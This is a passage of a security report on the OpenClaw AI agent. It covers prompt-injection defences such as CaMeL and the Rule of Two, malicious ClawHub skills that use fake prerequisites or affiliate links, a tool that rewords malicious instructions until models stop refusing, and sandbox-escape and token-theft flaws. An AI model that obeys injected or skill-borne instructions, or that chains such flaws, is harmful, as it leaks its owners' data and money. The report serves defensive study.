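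In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned and Willison discusses, all 720 injection attempts failed against recent Claude models in the coding agent Claude Code, with its automatic reviewer switched on. If the attempts were independent, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, 100 hostile messages would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one success. Willison welcomed the figures but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any reviewer could catch a normal-looking command to install a malicious package.

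### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) assumes that injections will sometimes succeed and limits what they can achieve. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The rule extends Willison's trifecta to harmful changes, such as deleting mail. An agent that needs all three should work only under the supervision of a person or another reliable check. Meta describes three ways for an email assistant to comply. It can read only messages from trusted senders, but then it misses mail from new contacts. It can work without real private data, but then it loses nearly all of its usefulness. Or it can write only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft, which slows replies to strangers.

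The iPad errand fits the last arrangement quite well. The agent can read the whole mailbox but can send messages only to the brother and a few other people on a list. An injected instruction could still make it send the brother something embarrassing, but couldn't make it forward a password to a thief.

The rule is hard to apply to OpenClaw because a session may never end. Meta counts the properties within a session and starts the count again with a fresh context. In OpenClaw's shared main conversation, a web page from last week may still be in the context when the agent opens a bank statement today. Even a new session loads MEMORY.md, so a poisoned memory can bring untrusted text into a session that seems to contain none.

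Human approval also protects less than it seems to. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests, and only 13.6 percent refused it. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm warnings blindly and that approvals work poorly for background tasks. Asking for approval only when a recipient is unfamiliar would produce fewer requests and make each one easier to judge.

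### Letting one agent read and another act

An operator can also separate reading from acting. OpenClaw recommends a reader agent, which the operator has to set up. It summarises untrusted material without access to dangerous tools and passes the summary to the main agent. OpenClaw's Gmail connection gives each incoming email a separate session, which isolates the conversation but leaves the agent with all its tools.

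*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tested this arrangement on 649 hostile emails, selected from 22,899 in an earlier competition because they had worked on a single agent using GPT-5 mini. When one agent read the mail and another held the sending tool, two attacks succeeded. When the reading agent also had to put its summary into fixed fields, such as sender, subject and action items, no attacks succeeded. With the fixed fields but no second agent, 92 succeeded.

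The result is encouraging, but the zero is weaker evidence than it appears. Cheng and Tsao selected only attacks that had already worked once, which set the single agent's failure rate at 100 percent, and some of those attacks might have failed on a second try anyway. They did not test attacks written to survive a summary, although injected content still reached 63.7 percent of the summaries in the full system. They also give no figures for usefulness, which could suffer if a summary leaves out a detail the user needs, such as an order number.

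### A planner that never reads the mail

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates the roles more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and answers questions about it, but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and stores the quarantined model's answers as values. For the iPad errand, the plan might look like this:

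```
question = read_latest_message(from: brother)
terms    = reader("What should I search for?", question)
emails   = search_mail(terms)
answer   = reader("Answer from these emails", question, emails)
send_message(to: brother, text: answer)
```

A hostile email among the results can change `answer`, so the brother might get the wrong model name or a dangerous link. The email cannot add a step that forwards a password reset to a stranger, because the planner wrote the steps before the agent opened any mail.

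Separation alone isn't enough if the plan takes an important detail from untrusted text. If the user asks the agent to send a document to the address given in an email, an attacker can supply the address without changing any step of the plan. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its origin and checks the tags before each tool call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through such a case, in which the recipient's address keeps its untrusted label after the quarantined model extracts it. A rule can then block the message or require the agent to ask the user first.

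The iPad plan has a subtler problem of the same kind. The brother's message determines what the agent looks for, so if an attacker took over his account and asked for a bank code, the agent would find the code and send it to the attacker. A strict rule could stop the agent whenever an outsider's message determines which private data that outsider receives, but it would also block the harmless iPad request. If the user tells the system to trust the brother with anything in the mailbox, the requests for the iPad information and the bank code both go through.

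With suitable rules, the protection does not depend on the model's behaviour. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves for a small email example that no forbidden message gets out, whatever the quarantined model produces. The proof also shows that developers can leak the private notes the rule was meant to protect if they let an attacker see the contents of refused requests. Showing only the name of the refused tool is safe.

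CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in the tests by Ma and colleagues, but it reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of the five models. Its planner can't read a to-do list and so can't plan the tasks on it, which rules out much of what people want from a proactive assistant.

Web browsing is harder still, because the planner has to prepare for screens it hasn't seen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a graphical screen and finds that performance depends mainly on the planner's quality. An attacker may still be able to change what appears on the screen so that the program takes a different branch of its plan, an attack called branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) adds a defense against this. When one model filled both roles, planning and annotation used 42 percent of all tokens with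 Sonnet 5 and 64 percent with Kimi K2.5.

### Following the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of taint tracking, in which each piece of data carries a label through later steps. This works poorly in an ordinary agent loop, because once the model has read one untrusted email, any later output may depend on it, and a cautious system has to label all of it untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that a strict check on outgoing mail would then always fail. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this over-tainting and describes designs that reduce it by storing data in separate variables, as CaMeL does. Many of these designs send an action that would break a rule to a person for approval, so careless approval is a problem again.

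Narrower checks can interfere less with ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues also tested ROPE, which accepts a sensitive detail, such as a payment recipient, only if it can trace the detail back to the user. Another defence, Progent, limits the tools available for each task. With either defence, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by at most 7 percentage points, and at most 11 percent of attacks succeeded for any type of request. For a personal agent, either seems preferable to a detector that disrupts a quarter of the user's errands. But ROPE would presumably block payment of a bill if the account number appeared only in the bill.

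*AOHP* (2026) builds such tracking into a modified version of Android, which follows private data even when it is copied or rewritten and controls when that data may leave trusted components. The paper compares OpenClaw's performance on this system and on ordinary Android, but it covers only everyday abilities such as operating apps and finding information, not resistance to attack.

Most protection made for OpenClaw is less ambitious. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) reviews several add-on systems and finds that most rely on rules of thumb and only partly control where data goes. Besides NemoClaw, they include IronClaw, which has leak detection and filters for hostile text, and SafeClaw-R, which checks skills and actions but does not track data between tools. Installing any of these usefully limits the damage, but the user still has to decide which accounts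 to connect to an agent that reads strangers' mail.

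## What risks come with add-on skills?

A model is supposed to follow the skills its user installs, so it is more likely to obey a malicious skill than an instruction hidden in an email. OpenClaw tells users to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them.

### How a skill reaches the model

A skill is a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md. The file starts with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. A skill for finding receipts might list useful search terms and explain where shops usually put the order number. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents, but most skills have no code. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,453 skills listed on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, on May 31, 2026, and found that only about 10 percent included code files.

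The model picks a skill by the short description in its prompt, and the user doesn't confirm the choice. The model will therefore pick a skill more often if its description is very broad. *SoK* (2026) reports that malicious skills on ClawHub used such descriptions to become active in many kinds of task.

When skills share a name, a copy in the agent's OpenClaw workspace takes precedence over one shared by all agents on the machine, and both take precedence over one that came with the software. Skills from ClawHub go into the workspace by default, so a download can replace a built-in skill of the same name. Since version 2.0, OpenClaw reports the replaced copies. An operator can limit an agent to a list of skills, but the list contains only names, so it would presumably allow the replacement too.

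### Skills the agent installs or writes itself

Installing a skill takes one shell command, which OpenClaw's default settings let the agent run without asking. Some skills encourage this, including one that instructs the agent to search ClawHub and install more skills from there (skills.sh, 2026). A user who reads that skill carefully may never see the ones it installs. An audit shown on skills.sh, a directory of skills, flags the risk that each download adds a stranger's text to the agent's prompt.

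The agent can also write skills. In an earlier design, OpenClaw kept each new skill as an inactive proposal until someone reviewed it, because a mistake in a skill can affect all later work of the same kind. Version 2.0 made learning automatic on new installations. According to the late November 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, a background run reviews a conversation after ten model calls and saves any procedure worth keeping. The change takes effect immediately, but OpenClaw saves the previous version first so the user can undo it.

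The undo button helps only users who notice the change. By default, the notice appears in the browser app but not in the messaging channel, so someone who uses the agent only through Telegram could miss it. Learned skills also bypass the operator's list of permitted skills. If a hostile email had led the model to treat a certain address as the destination for all invoices, the review could save that as a procedure. A scanner blocks skills with critical findings, but it may not flag a sentence about where to send invoices. The `propose` setting restores human review for background learning and seems the better choice for an agent that reads mail from strangers.

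### Plugins run inside the gateway

GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) records OpenClaw's position that plugins, which extend the harness with code, run in the gateway's own process and count as trusted. A malicious plugin can do whatever the gateway can, including using its stored logins, without having to influence the model's output. A sandbox for the agent's tools doesn't contain the plugin.

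Since version 2.0, OpenClaw has required an explicit review the first time a user installs a plugin from an arbitrary package, repository or archive. The user can cancel at that point, but an approved plugin still runs with the gateway's full privileges. Installing a plugin from an unknown author is therefore riskier than installing a skill from one.

### How this compares with npm and a phone's app store

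| Add-on | Who or what carries it out | What it can normally reach |
|---|---|---|
| npm package | The computer runs its code | Files and programs open to the user's account |
| Phone app | The phone runs its code in isolation | Its own data and whatever the user permits |
| OpenClaw skill | The model follows its text and may run its scripts | The agent's tools, files and accounts |
| OpenClaw plugin | The gateway runs its code | Everything the gateway can reach |

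A phone stops a weather app from reading the user's contacts without permission, even if the store's reviewers made a mistake in approving the app. A weather skill has no such limits of its own, because the agent that follows it already has access to the user's mail and files. A skill can list the programs and keys it needs, but OpenClaw uses this list to decide whether the skill can load, not to restrict what the agent does with the skill.

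ClawHub is closer to npm, which lets anyone publish and relies largely on finding bad packages afterwards. When the first large attack on ClawHub began, a publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

In February 2026, an attacker also used npm to install OpenClaw itself for people who had not asked for it. They released version 2.3.0 of the command-line program of Cline, an open-source coding agent, using a stolen publishing token. The release included an added installation script, which npm runs automatically, that also installed OpenClaw. It was available for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads, some of which probably came from automated systems.

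The copy of OpenClaw was genuine and the script did not start its gateway, so the direct harm was probably small. But a malware scanner would not have flagged the installed program. An intruder who wants a program that can run commands and use the owner's accounts may be able to install an existing agent instead of writing one.

### What a malware scanner can't see

Ordinary scanners look for code that resembles known malware, but a harmful skill may do its damage through instructions in plain English that the agent or the user carries out.

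Cisco's security researchers tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?". According to TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?*, the skill sent data to an outside party and used prompt injection without the user's knowledge. *OpenClaw skills guide*, a weaker source, reports that Cisco counted nine security findings, two critical and five high severity. This single example shows that such a skill can work, but not how common such skills are.

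Most malicious skills found so far rely on a fake prerequisite. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 of them, or 86 percent, used this method. The skill seems to offer something useful, but its instructions say that another program must be installed first. That program is the malware, and it comes from a different website. A scanner that checks only the skill's folder finds the link and setup instructions but not the malware.

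If the user installs a skill's fake prerequisite, it runs outside any sandbox around the agent. If the agent installs it, requiring the user's approval would help somewhat, but a user who wants the skill to work may well approve a step listed as necessary in the skill's instructions.

Other skills can harm users without containing malware. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two that were still on ClawHub in May 2026. One, `money-radar`, posed as an adviser on banks and brokers. Each time it ran, it instructed the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, so even a careful reading of the skill would not reveal what it would recommend later. The other, `letssendit`, directed agents to pool their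 owners' cryptocurrency for the launch of a token that the operator had already bought at the lowest price.

The model may refuse to follow a harmful skill, but attackers can reword the skill to avoid a refusal. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing program that rewrites a malicious instruction until it looks like a necessary step in the user's task. Starting with ten malicious skills, the program found working variants of all ten on an OpenClaw agent using Kimi K2.5, and of nine when the agent used Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models probably refuse more often, but a fake prerequisite also makes a harmful instruction look like a necessary step.

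### ClawHavoc and the competing counts

In late January 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, each checked by a researcher. Koi attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities, automatic updaters and connections to Google's mail and calendar. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it.

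On Macs, the fake prerequisite installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and server keys. Koi found only one skill written to steal OpenClaw's `.env` file directly, a supposed weather tool outside the main campaign. Auth0's account of the campaign as aimed mainly at that file doesn't fit these findings very well. Two other skills contained working code with a hidden back door that opened when the agent used the skill normally.

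Published counts of malicious skills range from dozens to more than a thousand, because researchers counted different things at different times.

| Who counted | When (2026) | What they counted | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Around February 1 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 (12%) |
| Antiy | By February 5 | Skills from twelve publisher accounts | At least 1,184 |
| Koi | By February 16 | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub | 824 (under 8%) |
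| *Technical Report* | Published in May | Skills confirmed by hand in an old copy of ClawHub | 76 |
| Koc and colleagues | May 31 | 67,453 skills with an automatic verdict | 206 (0.3%) |

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the Chinese security company Antiy counted 1,184 malicious skills in its analysis, *ClawHavoc*. One account was responsible for 677 of them. The total is more than 40 percent of all the skills Koi had found a few days earlier, so Antiy may have included deleted or republished copies, unless the marketplace was growing extremely fast. *Technical Report* (2026) says its count of 76 malicious skills is incomplete because its researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites another study, which looked at 98,380 skills from several public registries and confirmed from their behaviour that 157 were malicious.

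*SKILLLITE* also repeats the popular claim that about a fifth of ClawHub was malicious. Koi's own figures were 12 percent at the start of February and under 8 percent two weeks later. The share in May was far lower, partly because ClawHub had removed the known campaigns and grown to more than six times its mid-February size. But the May figure depends on an automatic verdict, and Koc and colleagues explicitly avoid using it to estimate how many skills are malicious.

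### How well the scanning works

ClawHub announced that it would check skills with VirusTotal, which combines the results of about seventy antivirus programs. *ClawHub skills safety*, an unofficial guide, dates the announcement to February 7, 2026 and says the marketplace hides a skill after more than three users report it. ClawHub later added ClawScan, its own system, which uses a language model to review the skill together with the scanners' results.

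Unit 42 found five malicious skills that these checks had not blocked between February and May. Two of them posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for financial charts, and used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, more than three months after Koi had described it. ClawHub's audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A third skill contained 22 megabytes of filler, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. The security company JFrog had reported this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42's report. We can't estimate from these five cases what share of malicious skills got through, but the checks should have caught the fake prerequisites, since the pattern was already known.

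Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners across the whole marketplace. VirusTotal checks for known malware, a static analyser checks for dangerous patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector checks for risky instructions and excessive access. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82 percent were flagged by only one.

| Scanner | Skills flagged | Of the 206 that ClawHub judged malicious |
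|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 150 |
| Static analysis | 4,434 | 26 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 14 |

VirusTotal flagged 73 percent of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, but these made up only about 3 percent of everything it flagged. SkillSpector flagged nearly half the marketplace yet missed almost all the malicious skills, because it measures how much power a skill has, not whether its author is dishonest. ClawScan judged 50 of the 206 malicious although no scanner had flagged them, based on other evidence such as the publisher's history. These figures measure agreement with the marketplace's own verdicts, nearly all of which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced, so the 206 don't include malicious skills that the model missed.

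ClawHub has changed its scanners since then. The late November 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists SkillSpector, Tencent's scanner A.I.G and ClawScan's own risk analysis. VirusTotal is no longer listed, although OpenClaw was still using its results in June. Its absence is surprising because it caught by far the most malware in the May comparison. The new combination may do better, but it needs a new test on skills that people have checked by hand.

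### False alarms

In the spring of 2026, OpenClaw reported closing more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month. About 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious. Handling these appeals took time that moderators could have spent on real attacks.

The scanner's false alarm rate can't be calculated from the two-thirds figure alone, because it depends on how many harmless skills the scanner flagged, including those whose authors never appealed. At the end of May, 25,504 skills were labelled "suspicious", more than fifty times the number of appeals. Some authors had presumably abandoned their skills or never noticed the label.

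ClawHub uses "suspicious" to mean that a person should look before trusting the skill, so many of these labels are not strictly mistakes. Koc and colleagues describe a Roku TV controller by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It was labeled suspicious because it could also accept commands through Telegram without clearly disclosing this or checking who sent them. The warning was useful even though the author meant no harm. But a label on 38 percent of the marketplace can't help users much in deciding what to install, and people who see it constantly will probably start ignoring it, as they do with approval prompts.

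Since version 2.0, OpenClaw has shown users one of three results before they install a skill: Safe, Review or Blocked. Users can't install a Blocked release, while one marked Review needs only the ordinary confirmation. This keeps false alarms from disabling thousands of legitimate skills, but it leaves users to judge the difficult cases.

OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes another approach: judging publishers as well as files. ClawHub checks daily for signs of abuse and can automatically warn and then ban an account. This should make a campaign with 677 skills from one account much easier to detect than examining each skill separately would. Attackers can respond by spreading their skills over more accounts, which takes little effort as long as publishers don't have to prove their identity.

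### Signatures and declared permissions

A digital signature can show that a file comes from a particular publisher and that nobody has altered it since. Version 2.0 added signed catalogues of plugins, and OpenClaw now rejects a downloaded skill if it doesn't match its published fingerprint. Signing individual skills was still a proposal in May. These measures protect against someone who tampers with a good skill on the way to the user. They would not have stopped ClawHavoc, because its publishers uploaded the malicious versions themselves.

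Declared permissions help ClawHub audit skills. The audit compares a skill's stated purpose with its text and with the keys, permissions and installation steps it lists. A weather skill that needs a mail password should stand out. But a harmful mail assistant can truthfully list mailbox access as a requirement and misuse that access later.

OpenClaw says that even a Pass does not replace the user's judgment. Most skills are short enough to read. In the May collection, the median SKILL.md that ClawHub judged clean had 3,955 characters, about two pages. Someone who can't program can still look for instructions to install another program, fetch new instructions from a website or send data somewhere unexpected. An update can add any of these, so the user has to read the new version too.

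## What flaws have been found in the agent software?

A vulnerability is an error in the harness that lets someone get around its rules, and developers can usually fix it with an update. Prompt injection and malicious skills, by contrast, can succeed even if the harness works as its developers intended. OpenClaw has had hundreds of vulnerabilities. When the project confirms one, it publishes an advisory that describes the flaw and names the version that fixes it. Many of these flaws also have a number in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and a severity score of up to 10.

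### The web page that could take over a private gateway

OpenClaw's browser app logs in to the gateway with a token stored in the browser. In January 2026 the app accepted a gateway address from a link, as depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains. If a user followed a link containing an attacker's address, the app connected to that address without asking and sent the token there.

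An attacker could use the stolen token even on the many installations where OpenClaw's gateway accepted connections only from its own machine. The user's browser runs on that machine, so a hostile page open in the browser could connect to the gateway and log in with the token. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from exchanging data freely with another, but they don't apply this rule to WebSocket connections. The server has to check which site each connection comes from, and OpenClaw's gateway didn't do this.

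Anyone with the token could do whatever the operator could, including turning off approval prompts and moving the agent's commands from the sandbox to the host. Mav Levin of the security company depthfirst, who found the flaw, told The Hacker News (2026) that users might expect these defences to limit the damage, "but they don't". They were designed to contain a manipulated model rather than an intruder with the owner's login. According to depthfirst, OpenClaw's default in January was still to ask before running dangerous commands. The current default settings have no such prompts, so an intruder would not need to turn them off.

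The flaw had a severity score of 8.8. OpenClaw fixed it on January 30 in version 2026.1.29, two days before depthfirst published its account, and the app now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address. depthfirst advised users to replace any token that might have leaked. On February 4, the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) reported no confirmed widespread exploitation. Later that month, SecurityWeek wrote that many people were still using older versions and that attackers were exploiting known flaws in them.

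### Five recurring design errors

Software often trusts a connection because it seems to come from the same machine. OpenClaw can take phone calls through Twilio, a telephone service that signs its requests so that the recipient can verify them. An optional setting made OpenClaw skip this check for requests that appeared to be local. According to GitLab, the setting was for users of the free version of ngrok, a service that relays outside traffic to a program on the user's machine. Relayed traffic can look local even if a stranger sent it. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) note in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that OpenClaw's documentation had described the setting as "less secure" when it was wrong. The fix removed the exception.

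OpenClaw has also misread shell commands. To enforce an allowlist, it must work out what a command will do before the shell runs it. The program `sort` has an option that starts another program. OpenClaw refused this option under its full name but accepted an abbreviation that `sort` also recognizes. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in OpenClaw* (2026), this affected only operators who had added `sort` to a list of safe programs. OpenClaw now expands abbreviations before checking them. In the same three days of February, it fixed two similar errors, one involving line breaks inside quotation marks and one involving BusyBox, a single program that contains many others.

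Another common error is to check one thing and then use another. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41296* (2026) describes how OpenClaw confirmed that a file path was inside the sandbox and then opened the file in a separate step. If someone changed where the path led in between, OpenClaw opened a file it hadn't checked. Version 2026.3.31 fixed this. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026) describes a case where the gap could be much longer, because OpenClaw kept an operator's approval of a script but didn't check whether the script's contents had changed since. Bluedot's *Finding a High-Severity Browser Security Issue in OpenClaw* explains how the browser tool checked the first web address but not a second one that it obtained from the first.

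Restrictions can get lost when one agent passes work to another. OpenClaw lets an agent send a message to another session, and it used to store that message as if the user had typed it. An agent that had read a hostile web page could therefore pass on instructions in the user's name. OpenClaw now records the message's origin and shows the receiving model a short label. This fix is weaker than the others because it works only if the model heeds the label. A related flaw arose between devices. According to NixOS, a caller with limited authority could exceed an exec approval if the gateway and the node had different environments. This flaw affected versions before 2026.6.5.

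An agent can also keep using access after an operator revokes it. Tasks can run for many hours, so checking permissions only at the start is not enough. If an operator removes a colleague's access at noon, a task the colleague started that morning may still be using it in the evening. The security company Trail of Bits found this weakness in an audit of OpenClaw, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own account. The repairs are in version 2026.8.1, the first release of OpenClaw 2.0, and version 2026.7.33, which has long-term support.

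### Claw Chain

*Claw Chain*, published by the data security company Cyera on May 15, 2026, describes four flaws that involve several of these errors at once. Cyera reported the flaws to OpenClaw in April.

| Flaw | What went wrong | What an attacker could gain | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing outside the sandbox | OpenClaw checked one location and wrote to another | Lasting changes to the host, such as a back door | 9.6 |
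| Leaking environment variables | The command check missed values that the shell would fill in | API keys, tokens and other credentials | 8.8 |
| Claiming to be the owner | OpenClaw believed a local program's statement that it acted for the owner | Control of the gateway's settings and scheduled jobs | 7.8 |
| Reading outside the sandbox | OpenClaw checked one location and read from another | Private files and credentials on the host | 7.7 |

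The attacker first needs some code running inside the sandbox, perhaps from a malicious plugin or through prompt injection. The attacker can then use the reading flaw and the leaked variables to obtain credentials, the ownership flaw to take control of the gateway, and the writing flaw to make the intrusion permanent. Cyera says each step looks like normal agent behaviour to conventional security tools. This is plausible, since agents routinely read files and run commands.

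According to The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*, the four flaws were in the part of OpenClaw that runs tools in an OpenShell sandbox and in its local service for MCP tools. Version 2026.4.22 fixed all four. The two sandbox escapes mattered most to cautious operators who had set up this sandbox, because a default installation doesn't have one.

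The reading flaw also closely resembled the one that OpenClaw had fixed only weeks earlier, in version 2026.3.31. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest that such flaws recur because OpenClaw's components make their own trust decisions in many separate places, so fixing one doesn't fix the others. With a shared function for opening files safely, developers would have to get the code right only once, though they would still have to use the function everywhere.

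### How many gateways are on the internet?

Scanning services such as Shodan and ZoomEye connect to large numbers of internet addresses and save the replies. Researchers can search those replies for signs of OpenClaw, such as the title of its login page. Most published counts of exposed instances range from about 28,000 to 135,000. Cyera's figures for May 2026 are about 65,000 from Shodan and 180,000 from ZoomEye.

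Growth explains some of the differences. An early Reddit post, which still called the software Clawdbot, mentioned just over 900 exposed gateways. But growth can't explain why ZoomEye's total was nearly three times Shodan's in the same month. Scanners can differ in which addresses and ports they try, which replies they recognise as OpenClaw, and how long they keep old results. Totals also depend on whether researchers count addresses or instances. One address can host several instances, and a home connection whose address changes may appear more than once in a cumulative count. Some of the apparent gateways may be decoys that researchers run to observe attackers.

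An exposed gateway may still require a login. The figure of 135,000 exposed instances is often cited with the claim that 63 percent required no login, which would leave about 85,000 open to anyone. That claim comes from a scan by an unnamed researcher, so it is weak evidence. If it is roughly right, the severity scores of some flaws are too low for those machines, because the scores are based on an attacker needing an account first.

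Scans also miss many vulnerable machines. The January flaw affected gateways that accepted only local connections, which no internet scanner can detect, so the totals do not show how many users were at risk. Even the lowest total is troubling, because a personal gateway rarely needs to accept connections from the whole internet.

### Where the flaws are

Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 OpenClaw advisories from January 31 to April 15, 2026 by component and type of attack. They also compared the code before and after the fix in selected cases.

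| Component | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Checks on shell commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Other tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox containers | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text in the model's context | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

Over half of the advisories concern the gateway and the messaging channels, where OpenClaw has to establish who is connecting and what that person may do. The gateway also had the largest number of serious advisories, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. Only 11 advisories concern hostile text in the model's context, but OpenClaw doesn't count most prompt injections as vulnerabilities, so the low number doesn't show that they are rare.

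OpenClaw's developers wrote each channel separately, without a shared way of identifying senders, and repeated the same mistake across them. Thirteen advisories, covering Telegram, Discord, Matrix and other services, describe how OpenClaw recognised permitted senders by names that can change. If a trusted contact gave up a Telegram username, whoever claimed it next gained the contact's access to the agent. The project's automated tests had confirmed that matching by username worked. When OpenClaw fixed the flaw, it reversed the test to check that a username does not grant access, and added a tool that replaces the usernames in existing settings with permanent account numbers.

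In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied what users and developers report. They collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, published between January and July 2026, and 358 GitHub issues labelled as security-related. Two language models selected 1,218 Reddit posts that might be relevant, and human reviewers kept 162 of these and 180 of the GitHub issues. Using a standard catalogue, the researchers identified 521 instances of 59 types of software weakness.

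Access control was again the largest group, with 35 percent of the 521 instances, followed by exposure of sensitive data (18 percent) and injection (17 percent). "Injection" here includes ordinary failures to check input as well as prompt injection. Some instances may describe the same flaw, and others may not be flaws in the code, since users also complained about bad settings. Akhond and colleagues did not test whether anyone could exploit the reported flaws.

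A check of 200 posts that both models had rejected found none that were relevant, but at the usual 95 percent confidence level, up to 1.5 percent of rejected posts could still be relevant. In a pool of 20,000 rejected posts, that would be 300 missed posts, nearly twice as many as the study kept. The study's figures are therefore a better guide to what people worry about than to how many weaknesses exist. The most common advice in the comments was to limit the agent's access (27 percent of 543 suggestions), followed by isolating the agent (17 percent).

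### Copies and rewrites

Switching to another agent doesn't necessarily avoid OpenClaw's flaws. The Chinese security company 360 used its own AI system to examine OpenClaw and ten derivatives, some built around OpenClaw's code and others written from scratch. It confirmed 23 flaws, four of them in OpenClaw itself. Two were critical, both in CoPaw, and ten were high-severity. 360 was also promoting the system it used, but says it reported all the flaws to the developers and to Chinese vulnerability databases.

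Products that include a copy of OpenClaw can include its old flaws. In one such product, 360 found a version in which, after someone logged in from a private network address, other requests from that address could reach part of the gateway without a login. A fix already existed, but the product's developers had not adopted it. Even diligent developers need time to test a new version, particularly if they have changed the code around it.

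Developers who write an agent from scratch avoid inheriting code but still have to handle the same difficult tasks. One independent agent blocked requests to local addresses but, like OpenClaw before it, missed an alternative way of writing them. Another used the filename of an incoming attachment without checking it, so an attacker could choose a name that placed the file outside the agent's folder.

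Extra safeguards sometimes had errors of their own. One rewritten agent used a six-digit pairing code and blocked anyone who guessed too often, but it identified guessers by information that they supplied and could change for every attempt. Someone could therefore try all one million codes if the agent was exposed to the internet.

360's survey is a reason to doubt claims that an agent is safe merely because its code is new. But it doesn't show that the derivatives are less secure than OpenClaw, because the products differ in size and 360 gives no measure of how thoroughly it searched each one.

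### The Trail of Bits audit

The audit of OpenClaw was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme in which AI systems search open-source software for flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that security engineers review the findings before passing them to a project's maintainers, and then help with repairs. The review spares maintainers much of the work of sorting good reports from bad ones.

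The auditors confirmed 24 flaws in OpenClaw: 2 of high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. ClawBeat reports that the project has fixed all those that required action. The recurring problems included access that continued after it was revoked, permissions that got lost between the steps of an agent's request, and differences between what OpenClaw checked and what it then used. OpenClaw also sometimes had several internal names for the same thing, so a rule for one name might not apply under another.

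The audit found no critical flaws, which is a good sign after the spring, when OpenClaw had published 14 critical advisories, though the auditors may have missed some. Less encouragingly, the flaws they did find had familiar causes. After hundreds of repairs, the auditors were still finding gaps between a check and the action that followed it.

### What counts as a vulnerability?

According to OpenClaw, GitHub showed 1,309 security advisories for the project between January 10 and April 30, 2026. That total includes private reports as well as published notices, so it is not the number of confirmed flaws. OpenClaw published 535 and closed 746, or 57 percent, as invalid. Of the 109 reports rated critical, it closed 95, or 87 percent, compared with about 54 percent of the others.

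Steinberger blames a large number of poor reports, some from people who wanted credit for finding a flaw in a famous project. Typical reports called it a vulnerability that the agent runs commands, or that someone who already has the token can misuse it. His account fits what Trail of Bits has seen in other projects. The firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that AI models rate every finding as critical unless given explicit guidance, and that a project's written description of its threats can greatly reduce false reports.

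Under OpenClaw's security policy, a reported flaw is a vulnerability if it lets someone cross a boundary that the software is supposed to enforce. Prompt injection that crosses no such boundary does not qualify.

The software has a flaw if a manipulated model can change settings reserved for the operator, and Snyk lists one such flaw among those OpenClaw has repaired. The owner may also lose an account if a manipulated model forwards a password reset email, but this doesn't count as a software flaw if the owner has allowed the model to use the mail tool.

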